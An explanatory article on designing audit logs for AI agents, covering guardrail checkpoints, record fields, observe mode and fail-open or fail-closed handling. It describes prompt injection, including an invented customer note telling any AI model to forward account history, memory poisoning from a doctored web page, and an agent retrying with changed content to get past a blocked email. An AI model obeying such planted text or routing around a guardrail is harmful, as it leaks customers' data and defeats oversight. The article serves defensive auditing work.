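# Audit logs for AI agents: recording guardrail checks, grouping them by request and naming the user

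## What an audit log of agent activity is

An audit log of agent activity is a chronological record of what an AI agent did, who instructed it, which automatic checks ran on its work and what they found. Organisations have reason to keep such logs because agents now send messages, change records and make payments. A complaint about one of these actions may arrive days or months later, and the person investigating it usually did not see the action happen.

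Audit logs are older than AI agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* in its glossary of computer-security terms as "a chronological record of system activities". Under NIST's definition, an *audit trail* must also be sufficient for someone to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events around an operation, from its beginning to its result. Agents make this reconstruction harder. An investigator can often work out what a conventional program did by reading its code, because the code fixes the steps in advance. But an agent's steps depend on what a language model produces during the run, so the investigator needs a record of the run itself.

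### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

A large language model on its own only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send an email. An agent is a language model that other software, called the harness, runs in a loop so that the model's output can trigger actions in other systems.

The loop starts when the harness gives the model the user's instruction and a list of tools, which are functions such as "read a customer record" or "send an email", each with a description of the information it needs. The model then produces either ordinary text or a tool call, which is a structured request that names one tool and supplies details such as the recipient and body of an email. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model receives on the next pass. The loop ends when the model produces an answer without a tool call. Florida Atlantic University's introductory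 page, *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, describes the same division of work, in which the model selects an action and the harness controls whether it runs.

Practitioners don't yet agree on what "harness" and "scaffold" mean. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) began with a researcher who had asked people at a machine-learning conference to explain the two terms and got differing answers. Some practitioners use "scaffold" only for the model's instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" only for the software that executes the loop. Others use "harness" for everything except the model. The broad sense suits a discussion of logging because every tool call passes through the harness before it reaches the outside world, so the harness is the obvious place to write the log.

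A request is everything an agent does in response to one instruction. A session is a series of requests in one conversation or one run of the software. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses these divisions, letting users run their own checks at the start and end of a session, on each turn of the conversation, and before and after nearly every tool call.

### Guardrails and the points where they run

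A guardrail is an automatic check on what goes into an agent, what it does or what it returns. Some guardrails are fixed rules, such as one that lets support staff read customer records but not payroll. Others are classifiers, which are models trained to recognise a category of text such as personal data. Each run of one guardrail on one item is called an evaluation and has one outcome. The guardrail may allow the item, flag it, redact part of it, require a person's approval or block it. If the check breaks down before reaching a result, the outcome is an error.

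Guardrails can run at four points in a request:

- on the user's message, before the model receives it
- on a tool call, before the harness carries it out
- on the tool result, before it goes back to the model
- on the final answer, before the user sees it

Microsoft uses the same four points in Foundry, its platform for building agents, though it still labels the two tool-related ones as previews. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, an open format for writing such checks, has eight. It has separate points for before and after each model call, and adds the start and end of a session.

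The tool call is the last point where a check can prevent an effect on the outside world. When Microsoft introduced the specification in June 2026, its worked example was an agent that must not email anyone outside the company. Before running a proposed call, the harness passes it to a rule that checks the recipient's address and refuses the call if the address is outside the company. A check on the user's message could not replace this one, because the message may not contain an address.

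Gaps in guardrail coverage are easy to create by accident. In Foundry, a guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the one assigned to its underlying model. Microsoft's documentation describes an agent whose own guardrail checks for violent content only in the user's message and the final answer, so nothing scans the tool calls or tool results in between. *Guardrails and human review* describes a similar limit in OpenAI's developer toolkit. When several agents work in a chain, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put the check next to the tool that causes the side effect. A log without warnings can mean either that the checks passed or that no check ran.

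### Prompt injection

Several common guardrails look for prompt injection, an attack in which someone places instructions in text that a model will process, hoping the model will follow them. The attack works because, as Microsoft points out, the model receives the developer's instructions in the same stream of text as the user's message, retrieved documents, tool results and anything an attacker has slipped into them. The developer can tell the model to ignore instructions found in documents, but that instruction is also just text in the stream, and nothing enforces it.

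The hostile text can come directly from the user or arrive inside a web page, a document or a database record. Suppose a customer enters a sentence in the "notes" field of their account telling any AI assistant to forward the account history to a certain address. A support employee later asks an agent about that account. The employee never sees the note, but the agent's database tool returns it with the rest of the record. If the model follows the note, then while handling the employee's request, the agent sends an email the employee did not ask for.

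Ordinary access control offers little protection here, because the agent may well have permission to read the record and to send email. Microsoft gives the example of a credential for the messaging service Slack, which is harmless while an agent posts meeting summaries but becomes dangerous, with no change in permissions, once the agent has read a confidential document. Classifiers have the opposite weakness, since they often examine text with no information about which tool will run next. An investigator who suspects an injection therefore needs the suspicious tool result and the later tool calls in the same record, in order.

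### Audit logs, debugging traces and usage metrics

A harness usually also produces debugging traces and usage metrics, which may draw on the same events as the audit log. They differ from the audit log in what they are for, who reads them and how much a missing entry matters.

Engineers use a trace to find out why a run was slow or went wrong. A trace in Microsoft's Foundry includes an agent's inputs, reasoning steps, tool calls, outputs, latency and cost. This can be far more detail than an audit log holds, but engineers are often looking for patterns, and can then discard most of what they collect. *Sampling*, from the open-source monitoring project OpenTelemetry, advises that a system whose requests mostly succeed at acceptable speed does not need 100% of its traces. Usage metrics are only totals and averages, such as the latency figures and counts of tokens (the fragments of text that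 models process) on Microsoft's monitoring dashboard for agents. The people who run the service or pay for it read these metrics, and losing a few events barely changes the figures.

Readers of an audit log, who may be compliance officers or outside investigators, need to answer questions about one particular event. A team that keeps a random one in a hundred traces can estimate its average latency well, but has only a 1% chance of having kept the trace of an email that a customer complains about. For this reason, *Audit Logging*, the documentation of a small open-source library, tells developers that critical audit trails must bypass sampling. The library provides a function that marks audit events to be kept.

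*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that keeping every trace is not enough to give a company an audit log. A dashboard may record every prompt and tool name but omit who approved an action, which person was calling, what category of data was involved or whether anyone has altered the entries since. The argument is persuasive about what traces commonly contain, but a trace that kept all its entries, included those fields and was protected against tampering would serve as an audit log.

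The name a product gives a log is a poor guide to what the log contains. Celigo, which sells software for connecting business applications, uses "audit log" for changes that users and administrators make to the configuration, such as editing a guardrail. It records what an agent did and what the guardrails decided in an "execution log". Celigo advises customers who are investigating a blocked run to read the execution log first and then check the audit log for a recent change to the agent or its guardrails. This is sensible whatever the logs are called, because the rule that blocked the run may be new.

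*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to the decisions of accountable people. These events mainly concern the management of a model, such as who approved the training data, which version was in service and who authorised a change. In one scenario, a bank's chatbot has recommended an unsuitable mortgage, and reviewers need to know which model version and instructions were live at the time. An agent's log covers an individual run, and an investigation into a serious error may need both kinds of record. A common format for such records is still at the proposal stage. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request for a meeting at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards,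 lists a data model for records among the things required.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing, which people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, met when an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility for any violation. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible, and the paper breaks auditability down into five dimensions. Auditing is the process of using that evidence to reconstruct what the system did, check it against policy and assign responsibility.

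Their example is a company's agent that looks up customer records, queries an outside service, and then writes and sends an email for an employee. A day later, the recipient complains that the email contained confidential information. An auditor then has to establish what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. These questions need different evidence. A perfect copy of the email shows much of what happened, but the auditor may still be unable to judge compliance if nobody recorded whether the policy required an approval and whether anyone gave it.

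The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly true by definition, because the paper defines accountability as something an auditor establishes from evidence. Ojewale and colleagues use a broader definition, in which accountability also requires identifiable people, a forum such as a regulator or court that can question them, and the possibility of consequences. On that view, the log provides only part of what accountability requires, and a company with an excellent log is still not accountable if nobody is willing to act on it.

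Nian and colleagues argue that even when a system stops bad actions, people still need to be able to explain why an action was blocked and trace the actions that were allowed. They point out that the software that intercepts a tool call can write the record at the same time. In their test of one such system, which they built themselves, interception, policy evaluation and the other steps added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call, while a language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. This is good evidence that recording need not slow an agent down much, but the test doesn't show that an auditor could reach a sound verdict from the record. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet audited a deployed agent from start to finish.

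### An invented example: Maria Ortiz's request

In an invented example, Maria Ortiz, who works in customer support, asks an agent to email a customer a summary of their account. The agent reads the customer's record, drafts an email and tries to send it to a personal address, but a guardrail blocks the attempt. The agent then prepares a second draft and sends it to the address the company has on file. Seven evaluations take place along the way.

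| No. | Point in the request | Guardrail and what it examined | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User's message | Prompt-injection check on Maria's message | Allow |
| 2 | Tool call | Access rule on reading the customer database | Allow |
| 3 | Tool result | Prompt-injection check on the returned record | Flag (observe mode) |
| 4 | Tool call | Personal-data check on the first draft | Redact |
| 5 | Tool call | Recipient rule on sending to a personal address | Block |
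| 6 | Tool call | Personal-data check on the second draft | Allow |
| 7 | Tool call | Recipient rule on sending to the address on file | Allow |

The seven evaluations come from four guardrails, three of which ran twice. They cover three tool calls, one to read the database and two to send an email. Evaluations 4 and 5 both concern the first attempt to send, one examining the text and the other the recipient, and they had different outcomes. No guardrail examined the agent's final answer to Maria.

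Evaluation 3 ran in observe mode, in which a guardrail records what it would have done but takes no action. Companies can use this mode to try out a new check before it can interfere with anyone's work. In this case, the check found something suspicious in the customer's record, but the record still went to the model.

The email reached the customer at the correct address, but a display that shows only the most severe outcome of a request would label this one "block". A log that kept only the successful send would also be misleading, because it would omit the blocked attempt. Nian and colleagues describe almost the same situation, in which a policy check stops an agent's first email and the agent tries again with different content. They observe that without a record of the first attempt, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy.

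An investigator could not tell from the seven rows alone where the personal address came from, because the table gives the outcome of each check but not the text it examined. The address may have come from Maria's message, from an error by the model, or from the text in the customer's record that evaluation 3 flagged.

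## What the record of an action must contain

Security standards for conventional software already set out what an audit record should hold, and most of this carries over to agents. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards for computer systems, covers the content of records in a control numbered AU-3. A record that meets AU-3 establishes six things:

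- the type of event
- the time
- the place
- the source
- the outcome
- the identity of the people, programs or objects involved

A log could meet this standard and still be of little use to someone investigating Maria Ortiz's request. The entry for the blocked email might be "send email, 14:02, support system, support agent, failed, Maria Ortiz". It includes all six items but doesn't show which address the agent tried, what the draft contained or what Maria had asked for.

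In its notes on AU-3, NIST suggests further content, such as destination addresses and the access rules that applied. It also advises organisations to consider keeping only what an audit needs, because extra information can mislead readers, make the entries they want harder to find and expose private data. Another control, AU-2, requires an organisation to explain why the types of event it logs are enough to investigate an incident.

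NIST plans to adapt its controls to single agents and to groups of agents, but in October 2026 the only draft on the page for its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* was an annotated outline for predictive AI. Until NIST publishes the agent versions, companies have to work out which extra fields to record themselves.

### What agents add

An agent chooses its own steps, so the record of each step needs a link to the instruction it served. The log should also keep the instruction itself, because the model may no longer have the original wording. In a long run, the harness often replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, a process called compaction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which the summaries kept on average only 17% of the constraints users had set. If an agent emails a customer whom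 the user told it not to contact, an investigator needs to know whether that constraint was still in the text the model received.

The tool's name and arguments (the details the model supplied, such as a recipient) show what the agent tried to do, and the result shows what the tool returned. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. An auditor would know the agent had used the database but could not reconstruct what it looked up.

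The record must also include the model and configuration versions, since the same instruction can lead to different tool calls if either changes. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a guide for heads of information security, includes guardrail and filter settings in this part of the record.

The record of a retry should identify the attempt it repeats. Each approval should have its own number, which the harness copies into the record of every action that relies on it. The record should also count how many times the agent has used the approval. Shah and Kathrotia describe how an agent that retries, hands work over or restarts after a crash can carry out one approval several times. Without the count, a payment that a manager approved once and the agent made twice could look like two approved payments.

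When one agent hands part of a task to another, the harness should record the task, the data and permissions passed with it, and the result returned. For example, agent A might delegate to agent B, which uses an add-on to retrieve sensitive data from an outside service. If the log contains only B's call, an investigator cannot see that A started the work.

Existing logs often lack these fields. Shah and Kathrotia describe a test in which other researchers replayed agent logs through a program that checks rules about sequences of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The program caught most of the attacks, but it also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

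Shah and Kathrotia tested their own, fuller record format on 240 runs, 120 of them with a planted fault. The full records were enough to find the step where the fault began in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone. Without the fields that trace where each piece of text came from, the full records' figure fell to 48.3%. The test favours their format because many of the faults they chose, which included inaccurate summaries and incomplete rollbacks, can't be seen in a log of tool calls. It is better evidence that tracing the origin of text matters than of how much a fuller log would help in ordinary incidents.

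### Attempts, results and configuration changes

The harness should write one record before it runs a tool and another when the tool finishes. If it wrote only the second record and crashed while the tool was running, an email could go out without appearing in the log. With both records, the log would show an attempt with no result, and an investigator could check the mail server to see whether the email was sent.

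The records of a call and its result need a shared identifier, because an agent may make identical calls seconds apart and the results may arrive out of order. The identifier also makes forgery harder. In the replay study that Shah and Kathrotia describe, a single line planted in a tool's output could defeat a check that relied on the source stated in that output. Matching each result to a call that the harness had issued prevented this.

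Changes to the agent's configuration need records too. "Configuration version 62" helps an investigator only if they can look up what version 62 contained, who created it and when. In Maria's request, the prompt-injection check on the customer's record was in observe mode. A record of configuration changes would show whether someone had switched off enforcement the day before or the company had never enforced the check. The audit log for Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, includes administrative events such as creating a plugin or updating an organisation's settings.

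Some agents can also save notes to a memory that the harness loads in later sessions. Shah and Kathrotia cite an attack in which a web agent read one doctored product page, saved the instructions hidden in it, and later recalled them on other websites. Saving such a note can change the agent's behaviour as much as editing a setting, so the harness should record what the agent saved and where the text came from.

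### A full record of the blocked send

The table below gives the attempt record for the email that the guardrail blocked in Maria's request. All the values are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 118 |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 14:02:11.204 UTC |
| Request and tool call | Request R-2071, call 2 |
| Initiator | Maria Ortiz, customer support |
| Account used | Service account of the support agent |
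| Instruction served | "Email this customer a summary of their account" (message 1) |
| Agent, model and configuration | Support agent 14, model version 5.2, configuration 62 |
| Tool | Send email, version 3 |
| Recipient | j.lind@example.net |
| Subject and body | "Your account summary"; first draft, stored separately |
| Text the model had received | System instructions, message 1, customer record returned by call 1 |
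| Retry of | None |
| Approval | Not requested |
| Hand-off from another agent | None |

The result record is shorter, because the shared call number links it to everything above.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 121 |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 14:02:11.392 UTC |
| Request and tool call | Request R-2071, call 2 |
| Status | Blocked before the tool ran |
| Reason | Recipient rule, evaluation 5 |
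| Returned to the model | Message that the recipient was not allowed |
| Effect | No email sent |

Records 119 and 120 would hold the two evaluations in between, which have their own fields. The draft in record 118 is what the model proposed, before the personal-data check redacted it. When the agent tries again, the new attempt record will have "call 2" in its "retry of" field. The later record has to refer to the earlier one because the harness only adds to the log and never edits existing entries.

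The row listing the text the model received helps explain where the personal address came from. An investigator can search Maria's message and the customer's record for the address. If it appears only in the record's notes field, a prompt injection is a plausible explanation. If it appears in none of the text, the model probably made it up.

### Two other sets of fields

Each record in Microsoft's Copilot log usually covers a user's prompt and the response to it. The record identifies the user, the time, the application, and the agent and model with their version numbers. It also lists every file, email or other resource that Copilot accessed to produce the response. For each resource, the record has fields for whether Copilot read, created or modified it, whether the action succeeded, how sensitive it was, any policy that blocked or restricted access, and whether Microsoft's software detected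 a prompt injection in it.

This would work well for investigating the first half of Maria's request, where the agent read a customer record containing suspicious text. It would be less useful for the blocked email, because the common fields Microsoft lists do not include a tool's arguments, an approval or a link to an earlier attempt, and they identify messages by number without reproducing the text. The schema is better suited to showing which documents an assistant opened than what an agent tried to send and to whom.

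Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, start from the individual tool call. They describe it by seven elements:

- the chain of people and software whose authority lies behind the call
- the operation
- the target
- the argument
- the scope of what the person delegated
- the time and session
- the evidence of where the relevant information came from

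The delegated scope is a valuable addition because it lets an investigator check the agent's action against what Maria authorised as well as what the software allowed. The support agent may have technical permission to email anyone, while Maria asked it only to send one summary to one customer. The seven elements leave out the result and the model version because Surapani and colleagues describe a call at the moment a system must decide whether to permit it. An audit log would need to add both.

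### Five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues ask what an auditor needs to reach a verdict, because a list of fields doesn't show how complete a log has to be. They divide the verdict into five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with policy, who or what was responsible, and what protects the evidence. Each part corresponds to one dimension of auditability, which has two metrics.

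| Dimension | Auditor's question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate: share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity: average share of the necessary fields present for those actions |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage: share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that the log shows. Gap burden: total length of the missing phases, in steps or time |
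| Policy checkability | Can an auditor decide compliance? | Structural policy decidability rate: share of rules that the log can settle. Audit detection latency: time from a violation until the log is enough to establish it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: share of actions with a full chain back to whoever started them. Attribution chain depth: average length of the chain recovered |
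| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Integrity strength: a scale from 0 (no protection) to 3 (digitally signed). Verification cost: time needed to check the whole log |

Suppose the relevant actions in Maria's request are her agent's three tool calls, and the log holds only the database read and the successful email. The action coverage rate is then 2/3. If the log has every necessary field for the database read but only one of the four needed to reconstruct the email, record fidelity is the average of 1 and 1/4, or 0.625. The missing attempt doesn't affect fidelity, which is averaged over recorded actions only. An auditor therefore needs both figures.

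Lifecycle coverage needs two metrics for a similar reason. A log that captures 90% of phases may be missing one step or a thousand, and only the gap burden distinguishes these cases.

The paper defines a run as auditable when seven of the ten metrics meet thresholds chosen for that deployment. The other three, detection latency, chain depth and verification cost, measure the quality of an audit rather than whether one is possible. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no evidence on where to set the thresholds.

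The metrics are also hard to calculate for a live system. Coverage is a share of all relevant actions, including any the log missed, so measuring it requires a second source, such as the mail server's records, or a test in which the true sequence of actions is known.

### When a missing field prevents a verdict

Nian and colleagues' Proposition 1 concerns structural policies, which are rules that a program can check. Checking a log against such a rule can find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log doesn't contain enough information to decide.

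Nian and colleagues treat a rule as decidable only if the log contains every field the rule requires, counted across all the steps that bear on the rule. If one required field is missing from all those steps, the auditor cannot reach a verdict. They concede that this is not a deep result, but it means that logging more events does not help if they all lack the same required field.

For the rule "no email to an outside address without approval", F contains the tool, the recipient and the approval status. Suppose a company has logged the time, agent, initiator, tool and approval status of 10,000 emails, but not the recipient. The recipient is in F but not in R, so the rule is undecidable, and more records in the same format would not change that. If the company starts logging recipients today, it can check future emails, but it can check the earlier ones only if their addresses survive somewhere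 else.

The proposition slightly overstates the problem for this rule. An email that someone approved complies whoever the recipient was, so if 9,800 of the 10,000 emails had approval, the missing recipient field leaves only the other 200 in doubt. The condition can also make a log look better than it is, because recording the recipient of one email puts that field in R even if the other 9,999 records lack it. A company would do better to list the fields that each of its rules requires and check each action's record for them. It should also record "not requested" where there was no approval, because a blank could mean that nobody gave approval or that nobody logged it.

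Other rules are undecidable because they require judgement, for example about whether an email disclosed information that could identify a customer. Nian and colleagues leave rules of this kind as an open problem.

### Whether to record the model's reasoning

Many language models can write explanations of what they are about to do and why. Practitioners and researchers disagree about whether an audit log should include these explanations.

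TechTarget's list of what to record includes "model reasoning", which it defines as how the model made its decision. There is a good case for recording this. If the support agent had written "the customer's notes ask me to use this address" before attempting the first email, an investigator would know at once to check those notes. The tool call alone would contain the address but not the reason for using it.

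The objection to recording a model's explanation of its actions is that the explanation may be wrong. Shah and Kathrotia warn that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so they have the harness write every record. Nian and colleagues don't require an audit to recover the model's internal states, and concentrate on actions such as tool calls, approvals and hand-offs. NIST's advice about surplus information also applies, since reasoning text can be long, misleading and full of personal data.

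The disagreement is only about the model's explanation of its decision. TechTarget's definition of reasoning also includes the data, guardrails, policy rules and outside resources that went into the decision, and the harness can record all of these without relying on the model's account. An investigator doesn't need the explanation to determine whether an email went to an outside address without approval. It can still be a useful lead, so a company that keeps it should label it as the model's own statement and store it apart from the harness's records. If the model wrote that Maria had supplied the personal address, but her stored message contains no address, the investigator should rely on the message.

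## How a guardrail check is recorded

Records 119 and 120 hold the two evaluations of Maria Ortiz's first email. An investigator needs to know what each guardrail checked, why it produced its outcome and whether that outcome changed anything.

### From the item checked to the harness's response

The record should identify the item the guardrail checked precisely enough for someone to find it again, since an agent may write several drafts. A Microsoft software library for recording agents' activity has fields for the content's type, identifier and hash. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a text, and it changes if the text changes. An investigator who finds a draft can use the hash to confirm that it is the one the guardrail checked.

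A guardrail's result also depends on how much of the conversation it received. Databricks, a data and AI company, offers guardrails in which a second language model, the evaluator, judges the text. According to Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, the evaluator receives only the latest user message or the model's response, not earlier messages or the contents of tool calls. A pass from such a check is therefore weak evidence that the conversation contains no attack spread over several messages.

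The record then gives the guardrail's name and version. If a language model runs the check, the version has to cover both the model and its instructions. Databricks lets customers set up a backup model that takes over when the main evaluator returns certain errors. Two checks by the same guardrail, seconds apart, could therefore use different models, so the record should name the model used for each check.

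A fixed rule either matches or doesn't, and the record needs only the rule and the value it tested. A classifier usually produces a score, which the harness compares with a threshold. A score of 0.62 leads to a block if the threshold is 0.5 and to a pass if it is 0.7, so the score means little without the threshold in force at the time.

Some guardrails produce a score that has no effect on the outcome. A Databricks evaluator for a blocking guardrail returns a yes-or-no answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, but any "yes" blocks the item, however low the confidence. If the evaluator omits the confidence, Databricks assumes 1.0. Only the evaluator's raw reply, which Databricks can also store, would show whether the evaluator reported 1.0 or omitted the confidence.

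One evaluation can find several problems. Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding* gives each finding its own risk category and severity, with optional fields for a score and the version of the policy it is based on. The record for a draft containing both a phone number and a bank account number would need two findings.

The outcome and the reason come next. Microsoft's library has one field for a reason that people can read and another for a code that software can count. Microsoft's sample code first sets the decision to "allow" and changes it to "deny" after the check finds hate speech. If the check crashed between these two steps, "allow" could remain in the record even though the guardrail had reached no result, so "error" would be a safer starting value.

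The last three fields are the mode, the time taken and the harness's response. The mode shows whether the harness was enforcing the guardrail's outcomes. The time taken shows how much the check delayed the user and can help explain a failure. For example, Databricks gives each guardrail call up to two attempts of 15 seconds, so a failed check that lasted 30 seconds probably timed out twice. The harness's response, such as passing the item on or withholding it, needs its own field because it doesn't always follow from the outcome.

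### The record of the redaction

The table below is the record of evaluation 4, in which the personal-data check redacted part of Maria's first draft. All values are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | 119 |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 14:02:11.354 UTC |
| Request and tool call | Request R-2071, call 2 |
| Evaluation | 4 |
| Item checked | Subject and body of the email in record 118 |
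| Hash of the item | Begins 7c41 |
| Guardrail | Personal-data check, version 9 |
| Finding | Bank account number, once, in the body |
| Score and threshold | 0.97; redacts at 0.80 or above |
| Outcome | Redact |
| Reason | Rule PD-4: no full bank account numbers in email |
| Mode | Enforce |
| Time taken | 148 milliseconds |
| Harness's response | Replaced the number with "[ACCOUNT NUMBER]" and continued with the new text |
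| Redacted text | Stored separately; hash begins e09b |

The record gives the type of data and its location but not the account number, because copying the number into the log would create another place it could leak from. An investigator who needs the number and has permission to see it can open the stored draft.

The record of a redaction needs a hash of the original text and a hash of the redacted text. With only the first, an investigator could confirm what the guardrail examined but not what the harness carried forward. Neither version of this draft reached anyone, because the recipient rule blocked the call. That outcome belongs in the result record, number 121, because the harness wrote record 119 before the rule blocked the call.

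The agent's second draft passed the same check in evaluation 6. The model may have left out the account number this time, or the check may have missed it. The investigator can find out which by reading the second draft, but only if the harness recorded the pass and the record identifies the text.

### Why allowed items need records

A log of only blocks and redactions is shorter and easier to read, but without a record of evaluation 6, an investigator would not know whether the personal-data check had approved the second draft or had failed to run on it. The company might then be unable to show that it had followed its own policy.

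Passes are also needed to work out how often a guardrail fires. Suppose the recipient rule blocked 40 emails in March. That is 4% of emails if the rule checked 1,000, but only 0.01% if it checked 400,000. TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing companies' use of AI models, shows these rates on a dashboard. It advises customers that a guardrail with a very high block rate may be too aggressive and that one with no blocks may have been set up incorrectly. When there are no blocks, 10,000 passes show that the guardrail is at least running, while zero passes suggest that it isn't.

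Records of passed checks are useful if a guardrail turns out to have a fault. If version 9 of the personal-data check couldn't recognise foreign account numbers, the company would want to re-examine every email that version 9 had allowed, and it couldn't list those emails from a log that recorded only blocked ones.

Even a log that records every passed check can have gaps. Databricks runs its blocking guardrails in parallel and stops the request as soon as one of them triggers. Its redacting guardrail runs only if all the blocking ones pass, so a blocked request has no redaction result. An investigator could wrongly conclude that the text contained no personal data. A short entry such as "not run: request already blocked" would prevent this mistake.

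Logs can also omit blocked requests. One of Databricks' tables for the main model contains only requests that reached that model, so it omits every request that an input guardrail blocked. Those requests appear in a separate usage table, with an error status and zero tokens. A block rate for user messages calculated from the first table alone would be zero.

### Observe mode

A team testing a guardrail in observe mode can read the items it would have blocked and adjust the guardrail if too many were harmless.

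A reader of the log could mistake a hypothetical block for a real one. TrueFoundry avoids this by using a separate outcome, "audit_mode_blocked", for requests that a guardrail let through but would have blocked if it were being enforced. The alternative is to record the outcome and the mode in two fields, which makes it easier to compare a guardrail's judgements before and after enforcement begins, but everyone who searches the log must remember to check both. In Maria's request, the record of evaluation 3 should contain "flag", "observe" and "passed on unchanged", so that nobody concludes the suspicious customer record never reached the model.

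Databricks calls its observe mode "Log". A guardrail that fails or times out in this mode silently lets the item through, so a week of the trial without hypothetical blocks could mean that the guardrail found nothing or that its evaluator was down. The team would have to check the evaluator's own table, which has a status code for each guardrail call.

Observe mode also can't show how an agent will react to enforcement. If the recipient rule had been in observe mode, Maria's first email would have gone out and the agent would have had no reason to try again. A trial can therefore estimate how often a guardrail will flag an agent's first attempt, but not how many retries enforcement will cause.

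### Failing open and failing closed

When a guardrail breaks down, for example because its classifier is overloaded or its reply makes no sense, the harness either stops the item (failing closed) or lets it through unchecked (failing open).

When Databricks is enforcing a guardrail, it fails closed, meaning it blocks the request if the check hits an error. This prevents a temporary fault from letting a request bypass the policy, but it also stops harmless work. If each evaluation independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error, a request with seven evaluations, like Maria's, has about a 0.7% chance of at least one. A company might accept this for an agent that sends payments but choose to fail open for one that summarises public web pages.

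Monitoring software from Grafana Labs can redact sensitive text before storing records of AI activity. If it can't load a customer's current redaction rules, it uses the last set it loaded. If it has no rules, it rejects the record with the reason "redaction_unavailable" and marks the problem as temporary. A log should show which set of rules was in use during such a period, because older rules may miss something that the current ones would catch.

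When the harness fails closed, it should record the outcome as "error", along with what broke and the fact that it stopped the item. If it recorded an ordinary block instead, an outage would look like many forbidden requests, and innocent people might come under suspicion. Databricks returns a "bad request" error for a policy block and a "deadline exceeded" error for a timeout, and both messages name the guardrail.

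When a guardrail fails open, its record needs even more care because the action goes ahead. The record needs to include the same error and state plainly that the item went through without a completed check. If it had neither, an investigator would see either nothing or a pass, and both would be misleading. An error alone isn't enough, because it may not show what happened to the item afterward. Google's screening service, Model Armor, records an error when it receives an unsupported type of content, according to Google Cloud's *View Model Armor trace spans*. An investigator would also need the harness's response to learn whether the content then reached the model.

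### Docker's governance records

Docker makes software that runs programs in isolated environments, including sandboxes for AI agents. Its governance feature checks an agent's attempts to reach a website, open a file or use a tool. Docker sorts the records into three categories. Management records cover events such as policy updates, evaluation records contain policy decisions, and execution records describe what happened when an action ran. Because evaluation and execution records are separate, a reader can tell when an action was allowed but not completed, such as when an agent had permission to connect to a server that was offline.

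An evaluation record contains one of five decisions: allow, deny, approval required, approved by a user, or refused by a user. It also identifies the policy and the rule that matched, and a denial includes one of six codes.

| Denial code | What happened |
|---|---|
| Policy deny | A rule forbade the request |
| Default deny | No rule allowed the request |
| Policy snapshot stale | The stored copy of the policy had expired |
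| Policy evaluation failed | Docker could not load or evaluate the policy |
| Governance blocked | Docker could not determine which governance applied to the user |
| Invalid request | The request was malformed |

Only the first two codes mean that Docker applied a working policy and the request failed it. Docker says it fails closed when the policy is stale, the evaluation fails or the request is malformed. "Governance blocked" can occur because a user belongs to several organisations, which is an administrative problem, not a sign of misconduct. These codes are the most useful part of the format because they help a company avoid counting its own faults as attempted violations.

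The decision field can still mislead an investigator who overlooks the enforcement mode. Docker's documentation has a sample record of an agent trying to connect to a website, which it introduces as a request "that a deny rule blocked". The decision in the sample is "deny", but the enforcement mode is "audit", which the same page defines as recording the decision without enforcing the policy. By that definition, the rule did not stop the connection. The mismatch may be a slip in the documentation, but an investigator could make the same mistake with a real record. An execution record for the same connection would show whether it went ahead.

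When a network connection requires approval, Docker blocks it and writes an "approval required" record. If the user agrees, Docker writes a second record with the decision "approved", but it doesn't retry the blocked connection. The approval applies only to later attempts, so an investigator who finds "approved" next to a web address might easily make the mistake of assuming that the original connection went through. If the user dismisses the approval request, Docker writes no second record.

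Docker's records contain no prompts, outputs or parameter values. This limits how much private information they can expose, but also how much a reader can learn from them. A record might show that a rule allowed an agent to use an email tool, but not what the agent wrote or which address it supplied.

### Cowork's classifier verdicts

Cowork is an agent in Anthropic's desktop app. In its "Automatically approve" setting, a classifier reviews tool calls that would otherwise need the user's permission. Companies can export a record of each permission decision, which includes the classifier's verdict as one of four values.

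| Verdict | What the classifier did | What Cowork did |
|---|---|---|
| allow | Approved the call | Let the call proceed |
| block | Blocked the call, or failed partway through the check | Denied the call |
| no_verdict | Ran but gave no usable answer | Denied the call |
| unavailable | Could not run or could not finish | Denied the call |

Cowork therefore fails closed, and the last two verdicts distinguish a broken check from a dangerous call. In a log with only "accept" and "reject", all three kinds of denial would look the same. However, a check that fails partway through can also end as "block". Anthropic warns in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, which uses the same four verdicts, that a partial outage can therefore appear as a rise in blocks. A team that sees such a rise should look for "unavailable" verdicts at around the same time before concluding that users or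 agents have started to misbehave.

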